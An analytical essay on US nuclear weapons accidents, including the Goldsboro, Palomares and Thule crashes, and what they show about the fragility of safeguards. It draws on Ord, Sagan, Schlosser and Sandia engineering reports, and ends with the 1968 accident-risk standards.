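# Nuclear weapons accidents as evidence that safeguards against catastrophe are fragile

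## Ord's list of accidents and the argument it supports

A nuclear weapons accident is a mishap in which a nuclear weapon falls from an aircraft, burns, goes missing or is otherwise seriously damaged. The US military calls a serious one a Broken Arrow, and the Department of Defense acknowledges 32 between 1950 and 1980. In several, the bomb's conventional explosives went off, but none caused a nuclear detonation.

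People have drawn opposite conclusions from this record almost from the start. In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* described one school that trusted the armed services' "fail safe" techniques and another that pointed to some 50 known weapons failures and doubted that so large an arsenal could remain intact through twenty tense years. More than sixty years have now passed without a known accidental nuclear detonation. The dispute is over how much of the credit belongs to safeguards (the devices, rules and practices meant to stop a hazard from becoming a catastrophe) and how much to luck.

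Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, lists nuclear weapons accidents in Appendix C of *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The list matters because of an argument in his first chapter. Ord thinks evidence that has come out of the archives shows that "we have only barely avoided full-scale nuclear war", even though such a war is in no one's interest and one might expect leaders always to back down in time. His opening example is the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships overhead, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on the flotilla's three other submarines, but B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

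That is a claim about leaders and officers on the edge of war. A bomber that breaks up in peacetime is a different problem, because nobody has made a decision and it is mostly hardware that prevents an explosion. In his chapter, Ord does not extend the inference to such accidents, let alone to safeguards in general. Anyone who uses the list of accidents that way is adding steps that need checking.

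Ord is careful about what he counts as evidence. In Appendix C, he also describes an American missile officer on Okinawa who, during the same crisis, reportedly received an order to launch nuclear missiles and held back because the alert level was too low for such an order to make sense. Tom Chivers retold this as fact in *Accidents waiting to happen* (The Spectator, 2020). But as the forum post *My review of Tom Chivers' review of Toby Ord's The Precipice* points out, Ord notes that other men who say they served at the Okinawa bases dispute the story, and he advises that until there is more confirmation "no one should rely on it in their thinking about close calls".

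### The Pentagon's list and its gaps

Researchers from the Departments of Defense and Energy drew up the list of 32 in December 1980 and January 1981, a few months after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints their summaries with comments. The researchers went through the surviving records and applied a single definition. An event counts if it involves a nuclear weapon or a component of one and leads to any of the following:

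- an accidental or unauthorised launch or use that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- a non-nuclear detonation, or a fire in the weapon
- radioactive contamination
- loss, theft or seizure, which covers a crew jettisoning a bomb from an aircraft in trouble
- a hazard to the public, "actual or implied"

Ord's list counts very different events as one entry each. In March 1956 a B-47 bomber vanished over the Mediterranean with two capsules of nuclear material in carrying cases and no bomb on board. In January 1958 another B-47, at an overseas base and carrying a weapon ready for a strike, broke a wheel casting during an exercise, caught fire and burned for seven hours. Firefighters fought the fire for the ten minutes the rules allowed, then withdrew in case the explosives went off, which they never did.

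The total has also changed over time. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, trace it from 17 in the first public list of 1968 to 27 in 1977 and then 32. They can find no reason for the omission of four failed Thor missile launches from Johnston Island in 1962, at least two of which the department had disclosed to the press. Some events were later removed, including a 1966 accident in which a warhead came off a Terrier missile on board a ship, fell about eight feet and was dented. The researchers who compiled the later list reclassified it as a "significant incident", one grade down. They called their list complete to the best of their knowledge, but acknowledged that the services had followed different reporting rules in the early years. According to the list's introduction, nuclear weapons are never carried on training flights, but its third entry is a B-50 that crashed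 in Ohio in 1950 on a training mission with a weapon aboard.

Eric Schlosser, the journalist who wrote *Command and Control*, a history of these accidents, calls the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary" in Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*. He says 16 of the listed accidents could not have produced a nuclear detonation, because the bomb was not fully assembled or had no nuclear material in it, and that worse accidents were left out. In January 1961, at Lakenheath in England, an F-100D fighter on alert dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engines. The fuel caught fire, and flames surrounded the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft until firefighters put them out. Schlosser thinks this accident was omitted because it happened abroad, where both governments could deny it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list includes accidents at overseas bases with the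 place names withheld, one of them an earlier crash at Lakenheath.

His larger source is the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a 225-page compilation dated October 1967, which Schlosser obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* posted in 2023. It has about 1,000 entries for the ten years from July 1957, some of which Schlosser grants are trivial. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. The study counts weapons and the compilation counts events, so the two figures can't be added and needn't agree. Replacing 32 with 1,000 would wrongly treat both as counts of near-disasters. The useful number for an argument about safeguards is the number of accidents in which a nuclear detonation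 was physically possible. By Schlosser's count, that is at most 16 of the official ones, plus an unknown number that never reached the list.

There is almost no information about accidents outside the United States. Schlosser says that we have no idea how many have happened worldwide, and names Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. He thinks the Soviet Union probably had a number of Broken Arrows, because of its high rate of industrial accidents and the 1957 explosion at the Kyshtym nuclear plant. This is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. In practice, "the accident record" means the record of the United States, which has published the most.

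### What keeps a bomb from exploding

An implosion bomb has a core of plutonium or enriched uranium inside a shell of high explosive. Detonators set into the shell, 32 of them in the first such design, have to fire within less than a microsecond of each other so that the explosion squeezes the core evenly from all sides. If the explosive goes off unevenly, as it tends to in a fire or a crash, the blast will usually scatter the core instead of compressing it. This is why conventional explosives could detonate in many accidents with no nuclear yield.

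Early weapons had a simpler protection. Crews kept the nuclear core in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb only when preparing to use it. When a B-36 dropped a bomb by mistake near Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, in May 1957, the explosives dug a crater 25 feet across and 12 feet deep, but the capsule was still in the aircraft, so a nuclear detonation was impossible. Schlosser regards weapons stored with the core elsewhere as the only entirely safe ones. The drawback is that somebody has to insert the capsule before the weapon will work.

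Designers removed that step with sealed-pit weapons, in which the nuclear material is built in permanently. Safety then came to depend on two requirements. The first is one-point safety, the design requirement that explosives set off at a single point produce no significant nuclear yield. It protects against a bullet, a fire or a hard landing, but not against the bomb's own firing system setting off every detonator correctly. The second requirement is therefore to keep electricity away from the detonators, which Schlosser calls "the bedrock of nuclear weapon safety".

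A chain of arming steps does that job. In a bomb of the 1950s or 1960s, the chain starts when the bomb leaves the aircraft and its arming wires are pulled out. Timers run, pressure-sensitive switches close as the bomb falls, a unit stores the charge for the detonators, and a radar or an impact fuze releases it. The chain stays interrupted unless the crew sets an arm/safe switch to "arm". These steps make a strong barrier if they fail independently. If each of four steps has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrongly closed in a given accident, all four close in one accident out of 100 million. But if an aircraft breaks up and the wires are pulled and the bomb falls just as in a real attack, three steps may close together, and the chance that all four close rises to 1 in 100. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Something close to it happened over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

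Handling errors could also start the chain. The physicist Harold Agnew, later director of Los Alamos, told Schlosser that on a visit to a NATO base in 1960 he watched a crew pull out the arming wires while unloading a Mark 7 atomic bomb. According to the National Security Archive, the weapons laboratories also had a recurring worry in the 1960s and 1970s, known as "popcorn", that an accidental detonation in one weapon might set off others on the same bomber or in the same store.

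Adding switches should make an accidental detonation less likely, but it also makes the weapon less likely to explode when ordered. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites Schlosser's point that a nuclear state wants a weapon that always explodes on command and never at any other time. If each switch in a chain has a 1 per cent chance of sticking when it should close, a weapon with one switch is 99 per cent reliable and a weapon with four is about 96 per cent reliable. For most of the Cold War, the people who set military requirements feared duds as well as accidents.

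### Sagan's test of two theories

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines whether organisations can manage a demand like that. Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whom Ord thanks among his expert advisers, compared how well two existing theories of accidents fit the history of American nuclear weapons. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes his short definitions of both. High reliability theory holds that extremely safe operations are possible even with extremely hazardous technologies, given the right design and management. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents with complex high technology are inevitable.

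High reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that seemed to do dangerous work very well, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. As Sagan describes the theory, an organisation should be safe if it meets four conditions. Its leaders must give safety a high priority. It must have redundancy, so that a second device or person catches what the first missed. Its staff must have the training, discipline and authority to deal with trouble on the spot. And it must learn by trial and error.

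The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways no one planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads faster than people can step in. Perrow expects such systems to have a serious accident sooner or later, however well they are managed, and thinks the safest course is to loosen the coupling or give up the system. On this view, none of the four conditions works as well as hoped. Safety competes with other goals. Extra safeguards make a system harder to understand and tempt people to take more risks. Discipline can turn into concealment, and people who fear blame will not report the errors that others need to learn from.

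The accident at Kirtland shows how one precaution can undo another. A locking pin held the bomb in its rack, but standard procedure was to remove the pin for take-off and landing so that the crew could jettison the bomb in an emergency. The bomb fell while someone was removing the pin.

Sagan chose American nuclear weapons partly because they were a hard test for Perrow's side. The stakes were enormous, money was plentiful, personnel were under military discipline and the visible record looked excellent, so if the optimistic theory held anywhere, it should have held there. Sagan studied formerly classified files on the handling of weapons and on the warning systems during the Cuban crisis, on the 1968 bomber crash near Thule, Greenland, and on what the services learned afterwards. In one of his cases, on a night in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure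 climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan concluded that redundancy, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe, and that political manoeuvring and even cover-ups had limited what anyone learned. He predicted that a serious accident would eventually happen unless the United States radically changed how it deployed its weapons. The 1967 compilation supports his claim about learning. Its stated purpose was to inform commanders and others responsible for nuclear weapons, with quarterly additions. Yet Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, the leading safety engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American bombs,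 first saw it when Schlosser showed it to them, and many of the accidents in it were new to them. Sagan's prediction is harder to judge because it has no date, so the absence of any official Broken Arrow since 1980 cannot refute it. For the same reason, the prediction should not get full credit for being consistent with that absence.

Todd La Porte, a Berkeley political scientist and one of the researchers whose studies Sagan had drawn on, replied in 1994 with an article called "A Strawman Speaks Up". He objected that his group had described what certain unusually reliable organisations do. It had not promised that doing those things guarantees safety, and it did not see its findings as a rival to Perrow's. If La Porte is right, Sagan refuted a stronger claim than his opponents had made. The near misses still happened, but both camps can account for them, because in a near miss some safeguards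 fail and the catastrophe still does not happen. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports both that several accidents nearly ended in nuclear explosions and that at least some of the safety systems worked.

Counting outcomes will not settle how fragile the safeguards are. UNIDIR compares confidence in a clean record to that of a Thanksgiving turkey, which has more evidence of the farmer's kindness every day until the last. If each of the 16 listed accidents that Schlosser does not rule out had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in a nuclear detonation, there would still be nearly a 1 in 5 chance that none of them did. The same record would also be unsurprising if the chance each time had been one in a million. But Schlosser goes too far when he says that anything with odds above zero is bound to happen. That follows if the yearly risk stays constant, but if it starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every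 decade, the total risk over all future time is only about 2 per cent.

### The argument in premises

The steps below are a reconstruction of the argument that the accident list supports, and they go further than Ord's chapter on nuclear war.

1. The people who built and handled nuclear weapons knew that an accidental nuclear detonation would be a disaster of the first order.
2. They had strong motives to prevent one, and great resources for doing so. *(For the cases to test.)*
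3. Their safeguards failed repeatedly all the same, and sometimes very little was left between an accident and a nuclear detonation. *(For the cases to test.)*
4. They had trusted those safeguards more than the facts warranted. *(For the cases to test.)*
5. People who guard against other catastrophes have no stronger motives, no greater resources and no easier task.
6. So safeguards elsewhere deserve less trust than their designers give them.

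The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is weaker, because the institutions that wanted weapons never to explode by accident also wanted them always to work when used. A critic can say that the record shows what happens when safety competes with another goal, which may not be the case everywhere. Premise 4 usually goes unstated, and there is evidence against it. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense wrote in a public handbook that "there is always a possibility" of an inadvertent explosion. Designers who say this in print are not claiming perfection, so what matters is what odds they privately assumed and whether the accidents proved them wrong.

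Premise 5 extends the conclusion to other fields, including powerful AI, and nuclear history cannot establish it. One point in its favour is that high reliability theory relies on learning by trial and error, which Ord argues is impossible with existential risks because they allow no second chances. Near misses are then the only trials available, and people can learn from them only if someone records them and passes them on.

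The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The lists establish its first half, since nobody denies that bombs fell, burned and went missing, but they provide little evidence about the second. Assessing the second half requires examining each crash to find out which devices failed, which held, and whether those that held did so because someone had designed them for such an accident.

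## Goldsboro and Palomares: what prevented a nuclear explosion

In August 1958 an officer privately told President Eisenhower that, with proper safety controls, the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation of the new sealed-pit weapons was "extremely remote" and in fact "approaches zero". Earlier that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk a "negligible factor", because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before such a weapon could explode. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) includes both documents and a third in which Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that if a crash set off a sealed-pit weapon's conventional explosives, plutonium could scatter well beyond the blast, and evacuation and cleanup might be necessary.

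Weapons engineers were more guarded than the briefing officer. A Sandia study of February 1959, apparently drafted by the physicist Carl Carlson, put the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error. Carlson described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", since a weapon kept ready for use could never be absolutely safe. His estimate did not cover a bomb thrown out of a disintegrating aircraft, as happened two years later.

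### Two bombs over North Carolina

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52G on airborne alert was refuelling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The leak grew until the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot headed back to Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro, and was testing the controls at around 10,000 feet when he lost control and the aircraft broke up. Three of the eight crew died. The bomber's two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, fell separately. This type of bomb was built to explode on hitting the ground, which produces heavy fallout. Wellerstein estimates that one such explosion would have spread lethal levels of fallout over nearly a thousand square miles.

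H. D. Bickelman, a Sandia engineer, reached the base that night. His *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) describes the wreckage of both bombs part by part. The rules for airborne alert required three precautions: a sealed lock on the bomb rack, cockpit arming switches sealed on "safe", and safing pins through the rods that start the bomb's electrical system. The surviving crew said the switches were on "safe" when they bailed out.

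Weapon 1 left the aircraft at about 9,000 feet. A lanyard ran from its safing pins to the crew compartment so that the crew could pull the pins without entering the bomb bay. The aircraft's break-up pulled the lanyard instead. Bickelman found the pin holes undamaged and inferred that the pins had come out much as they would in a deliberate release.

From then on the bomb behaved as it would have in an attack. As it fell away, the arming rods came out and triggered a generator. Its single electrical pulse fired a low-voltage battery and started a timer. The parachute opened, and a pressure-sensitive switch closed on the way down. After 42 seconds the timer finished and fired the high-voltage battery, which powers the detonators. The bomb landed upright in soft ground with its parachute in the trees, and the impact crushed the fuze in its nose, which in wartime would have given the signal to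 fire.

The detonators had no power because the arm/safe switch was still on "safe". In that position it blocked the current to a second switch, which stayed open and kept the high-voltage battery disconnected from the firing unit.

Weapon 2 separated from the aircraft at a much lower altitude, and its parachute did not open. Bickelman could not determine why, because the mechanism that should have released the parachute had operated. The pins and rods had come out of this bomb too, so its generator and low-voltage battery worked and its timer started, but the bomb hit the ground after 12 to 15 seconds and its high-voltage battery never fired.

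The recovery team was alarmed by the arm/safe switch, which they dug out of the mud several days later. Jack ReVelle, one of the bomb disposal officers, recalled his sergeant telling him that it was on "arm". Examination showed that the impact had turned the indicator and torn the switch's moving parts away from its contacts. Electrically, the switch was in neither the "arm" nor the "safe" position, and Bickelman concluded that the contacts had never moved to "arm". Even a properly armed switch could not have exploded Weapon 2, because there was no high voltage for it to release.

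| Component | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Came out | Came out |
| Generator and low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12–15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | On "safe" | Indicator on "arm", contacts broken |
| Firing unit | Uncharged | Uncharged |

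Weapon 2 left a crater nine feet across, and people at the site at first wrongly assumed that its conventional explosives had gone off. According to *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, the Pentagon reported the explosion to Congress on the day of the crash and corrected itself two days later. Yet a 1987 Sandia history of weapon safety, which Wellerstein quotes, still states that the explosives detonated. A Sandia engineer had settled the question 26 years earlier, so Sagan's doubts about how well these organisations learned from accidents apply to the laboratory here.

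### How many safeguards failed

Popular accounts disagree about how many of Weapon 1's safeguards failed. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in 1962 that five of six interlocks had failed. The radio station KVPR (2013) cites a 1983 remark by Robert McNamara, the former secretary of defense, that the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps needed for detonation. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reported that three of four fail-safe devices failed. Hansen gives the same fraction, but his three devices include the rods, the generator, the timer, the pressure switch and both batteries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation relays a version in which removing the safing pins prevented the detonation, when in fact removing them helped arm the bomb.

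All but the last of these accounts can be reconciled with Bickelman's findings, because they divide the same sequence into different numbers of parts. But a high count of failed safeguards makes it sound as if the accident overcame a series of protections, when most of those parts were never meant to stop an accident. The timer gives the bomber time to get clear, and the pressure switch checks that the bomb has fallen far enough. Both are designed to operate whenever a bomb drops. The high-voltage switch that stayed open is not an extra safeguard either, because it can close only if the arm/safe switch lets current through.

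It is more useful to count the three precautions in the alert rules, two of which failed. The rack lock made no difference because the aircraft broke up around it. Searchers found Weapon 2's rack with its pins still in place and a large piece of the aircraft attached. The safing pins failed on both bombs. The switches held, and on Weapon 1 nothing else prevented a nuclear explosion.

### Whether the switch simply worked

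Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, and that the arm/safe switch, the main safety device, had prevented the full operation of Weapon 1. His account supports the view that the accident was a success for the safeguards.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, took another view in 1969. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* gives the title of his memo as "Goldsboro Revisited or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-bomb". Jones was correcting a popular account that had exaggerated the bomb's yield, so he had no obvious motive to overstate the danger. He still concluded that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe, and that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert.

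Jones and Bickelman agree about what happened to Weapon 1 but disagree about how far anyone should have relied on the switch. A 28-volt signal from the cockpit was enough to move it to "arm", and Jones thought a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft could credibly supply one. According to the Sandia history of 1987, the wire to the switch might be tens of feet long, and nobody could show that a severe accident would never put 28 volts on it. In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, which Wellerstein transcribed, one engineer says that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say that a single switch prevented a nuclear detonation. Another adds that switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in "some 30-some incidents".

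That figure is less damning than it sounds, because it lacks a denominator. The United States handled thousands of these weapons for years, so thirty incidents could mean a very low rate. The engineer also doesn't say how many involved a crash. But the rate in ordinary handling is a poor guide to the risk in a bomber that is breaking apart, where damaged wiring is to be expected.

Better evidence came from Yuba City, California, a few weeks after Goldsboro, when another B-52 crashed with two Mark 39s on board. Their newer arm/safe switch was supposed to keep even the low-voltage battery from firing while the switch was on "safe", but the battery in one bomb fired anyway. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's analysts thought a short circuit in a cable had probably let current bypass the switch. The switch did not move to "arm", so the bomb was not about to explode. But the crash apparently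 produced the sort of stray connection that Jones worried about.

McNamara seems to have had the same danger in mind. According to the notes of a meeting in January 1963, he described crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. The remark deserves less weight than Jones's memo because McNamara was not a weapons engineer, the words come from someone else's notes, and frightening accidents supported his argument against delegating authority to use nuclear weapons. The Texas crash was probably the 1958 crash of a B-47 near Dyess Air Force Base, in which the conventional explosives of a Mark 39 went off without any nuclear yield.

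The switch worked as designed, keeping the bomb safe unless a 28-volt signal arrived, but it was not designed to distinguish the crew's signal from a stray one. No stray signal arrived at Goldsboro, and nobody has published a credible estimate of how likely one was. The accident establishes that Weapon 1 was one failure away from a nuclear detonation, but not that a detonation was probable.

Goldsboro also provides some evidence about whether the designers were complacent. The authorities had approved the newer switch in January 1960, a year before the crash, so they knew the older arrangement had a weakness. They still kept flying unmodified bombs, including both of those at Goldsboro. After the crash, they took the remaining unmodified Mark 39s off deployment until technicians had modified them. This supports the charge of misplaced trust, but it also shows that engineers had found the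 fault before the accident and that the services acted quickly afterward.

### Why the odds could not be multiplied

The Joint Chiefs had been reassured by four separate mechanisms, but Goldsboro was a common-cause failure, in which the break-up of the aircraft defeated two of the three precautions at once.

I made up the following numbers to illustrate how much protection is lost that way. Suppose the rack lock, the safing pins and the arm/safe switch each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. Now suppose that the aircraft breaks up on one flight in 10,000, and that a break-up always defeats the lock and the pins. If the switch still fails only one time in 1,000, break-ups alone cause all three to fail on one flight in 10 million, a hundred times as often. If damaged wiring makes the switch fail in one break-up out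 of 50, all three fail on one flight in 500,000.

At Goldsboro, the breakup of the fuselage both released the bombs and pulled their pins within the same few seconds, because the rack was bolted to the airframe and the lanyard tied the pins to the crew compartment. The lanyard was there for the crew's convenience. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about the lanyards in 1959, though he did so because he wanted arrangements that suited operations better. J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, who wrote Sandia's other report on the crash, concluded that lanyard-operated pins could not be relied on in an accident of this kind and urged that every similar bomb on airborne alert be modified quickly.

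The switch was on the same aircraft as the other two precautions, but it needed electricity to operate, so pulling on it did nothing. It therefore survived a break-up that defeated the other two, which supports the case for redundancy. The protection would have been lost if the break-up had also crossed the wrong wires. By October 1961 Sandia's engineers had moved a long way from the language of 1958. In a report released by the National Security Archive (2022), they wrote that equipment malfunctions were "never assumed to be negligible".

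### Palomares

On 17 January 1966 another B-52G from Seymour Johnson collided with its tanker at about 31,000 feet over the south-eastern coast of Spain. All four men in the tanker and three of the seven in the bomber died. The B-52's four Mark 28 hydrogen bombs came down in and around the village of Palomares.

One bomb landed by parachute and remained largely intact. Two hit the ground hard on opposite sides of the village, and their conventional explosives went off. The fourth drifted out over the Mediterranean under its parachute and sank. Hansen lists an Air Force study from that February of how all four bombs fell, but the best clue to the missing one came from a local fisherman, Francisco Simó Orts, who had seen a large parachute enter the water. In March the small research submarine *Alvin* found the bomb about half a mile down. The line broke during the first attempt to lift it,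 and the bomb slid deeper. The Navy finally raised it on 7 April, 80 days after the collision.

The two explosions produced no nuclear yield, so one-point safety held both times. Unlike at Goldsboro, safety did not depend on which wires happened to touch, because the designers had foreseen that a crash might set off the explosives and had shaped the weapon accordingly. But two explosions are a small sample, so confidence in one-point safety has to come mainly from the physics and from testing.

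One-point safety does not keep plutonium inside a bomb once the explosives have gone off. At Palomares, the blasts and the wind spread it over about two square kilometres of farmland and houses. Estimates of the amount run to several kilograms. American troops removed some 1,400 tons of the most contaminated soil and vegetation for burial in South Carolina, and ploughed or watered less contaminated ground to dilute the plutonium. Strauss had described this outcome almost exactly eight years before, and the authorities had accepted the risk of it in order to keep complete weapons in the air.

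The clean-up was also incomplete. Later Spanish surveys found much more contamination than the original operation had treated, and Spain fenced off the worst areas. In 2015, when about 50,000 cubic metres of affected soil remained, the two governments signed a statement of intent to negotiate a further clean-up, with the soil to go to the United States. In 2023 Spain was still asking the Americans to remove it.

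It is much less clear how close Palomares came to a nuclear detonation. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia safety engineer who knew these weapons well, later wrote that the danger was "similar to that in the Goldsboro accident". Some evidence supports his view. The National Security Archive reports that in the 1970s Sandia's experts listed the Mark 28 among four weapons needing urgent attention because of concerns about accidental nuclear detonation. The collision also happened more than three times as high as the break-up over North Carolina, so the bombs' timers had longer to run as they fell.

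However, a weakness in the Mark 28 does not show what happened inside the four Palomares bombs. The argument about Goldsboro rests on Bickelman's list of which parts of Weapon 1 had operated. Public accounts of Palomares mostly cover parachutes, explosives and plutonium, and omit the arming systems. Two of the bombs blew apart, which destroyed much of the evidence. The closest parallels to Weapon 1 are the bomb that landed nearly intact and the one that fell into the sea. Peurifoy's comparison holds only if at least one of them went through most of its arming sequence with little besides a vulnerable switch to stop it. That may have happened, but his opinion is weaker evidence for it than Bickelman's list is for Goldsboro.

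## Thule and the safety standards that followed

On 21 January 1968, two years after Palomares, a B-52G on airborne alert caught fire off the north-west coast of Greenland. A pilot had stowed foam cushions over a heating vent. When the cabin grew cold, he drew extra hot air from the engines, the heater failed to cool it, and the cushions ignited. The crew used up their extinguishers, lost electrical power and could not see their instruments through the smoke. Six of the seven men ejected over Thule Air Base and survived. The co-pilot, who had given up his ejection seat to a relief pilot, died trying to escape through a hatch. The abandoned bomber turned around and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles west of the base.

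The B-52 that crashed near Thule was carrying four Mark 28 hydrogen bombs, the type that fell at Palomares. The conventional explosives in all four went off on impact without any nuclear yield, and plutonium spread over the ice with the burning fuel. Americans and Danes worked through the Arctic night to remove the contaminated ice and snow before the spring thaw. The general in charge said they removed 93 per cent of the contaminated material. Investigators never accounted for the second, thermonuclear stage of one bomb.

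The United States ended airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Stevens's history of weapon safety, security and control, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), records that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had already cut back the flights after Palomares, supposedly because costs were rising and missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. In 1966, McNamara had proposed stopping them, which would have saved $123 million a year. The Joint Chiefs objected, and a compromise kept four bombers on alert each day.

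### A bomber to watch a radar

From 1961, SAC also kept one of those bombers circling near Thule to check on the base's large radar, which would provide early warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If the link to the radar failed, commanders would need the B-52's crew to tell them whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had broken. Sagan devotes the fourth chapter of *The Limits of Safety* to this arrangement because it shows how a redundant safeguard can create a hazard of its own.

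The B-52 near Thule proved useful on the night of 24 November 1961, when SAC headquarters lost all its links to the warning radars and to the North American air defence command at the same moment. The links all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated, although planners had thought the routes were independent. Bomber crews started their engines and waited for orders until the B-52 confirmed by radio that the base at Thule was still there.

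But the observers' bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. Sagan asks what headquarters would have seen if one had exploded with a nuclear yield near the base. The radar link would probably have gone dead, the bomber's crew would have stopped answering, and sensors around Thule would have reported a nuclear explosion. A Soviet strike on the radar would have produced the same signals. SAC had not told civilian leaders that it kept a bomber over Thule, so they would have had no reason to suspect that the bomber was the cause.

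Sandia's engineers had warned in a 1959 study, since published by the National Security Archive, that "an accident might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". Fred Iklé, a former under secretary of defense, later said that a nuclear explosion at Thule would have brought the country "very close to the edge of nuclear war by accident".

That may be too strong for the accident as it happened. The pilot had declared an emergency by radio 17 minutes before the crash, the warning radars in Alaska and England would have shown no attack, and no further explosions would have followed. A bomber that blew up without a distress call during a crisis would have been much more dangerous. Sagan's scenario requires two unlikely events, a nuclear detonation and then a misreading of it. His argument is strongest on the second, because commanders were more likely to mistake an accident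 for an attack at Thule than almost anywhere else. SAC had sent the bombs there as part of a precaution against false alarms, although an unarmed aircraft could have kept watch instead.

Extra safeguards can also make people careless, which Sagan calls "the problem of redundancy problem" in *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book in The American Scholar. His example is from August 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody checked the type of missile because everyone assumed someone else would. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), adds that if the bomber had crashed or caught fire, the airmen would not have known to follow the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons.

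Suppose, for example, that an inspector working alone misses 1 per cent of errors. Two such inspectors working independently would together miss 1 in 10,000. But if each relies on the other and so misses 20 per cent, together they would miss 4 per cent, four times as many as one inspector working alone.

### What "one in a million" meant

On 14 March 1968, less than eight weeks after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, issued new limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. According to Stevens, Walske had begun discussing the limits with Sandia's engineers in 1967, before the crash, because he worried about the wording of the old requirement. The crash probably added urgency.

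A typical specification had required the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from a random component failure not to exceed one in a million during storage, transport and handling, without specifying whether this limit applied per weapon, per type of weapon or per year. Walske saw that if it applied per weapon, the country might be accepting a large total risk. With 10,000 weapons, a one in a million chance for each means about a one in 100 chance that at least one will explode. Stevens writes that no one in authority could have accepted such a figure politically. The United States had closer to 30,000 weapons at the time, which would raise the chance to about 3 in 100.

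Sandia's designers had meant something else, namely one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident. Walske's letter turned this into a limit for accidents and added a much stricter one for everyday conditions:

- In normal storage and operation before launch, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
- In an abnormal environment before launch, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per exposure or accident.
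- After launch, but before the final arming signal, it must not exceed one in 10,000.

For 10,000 weapons, the first limit gives a total risk of one in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk", but that total excludes accidents.

The National Security Archive summarises the standard differently, as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons, in both normal and abnormal environments. Stevens reprints the text of the limits, which refers neither to years nor to the size of the arsenal. For normal conditions, the two versions agree if a warhead lasts ten years, because one in 100,000 over ten years is one in a million per year. For accidents they do not agree, because the yearly risk depends on how many accidents happen, which the Archive's version leaves out. In the 1960s the armed services reported about 130 accidents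 and incidents a year. If each had exposed one weapon to an abnormal environment, the yearly risk from weapons that just met Walske's limit would have been about one in 7,700. That figure is too high, because most of these events were minor.

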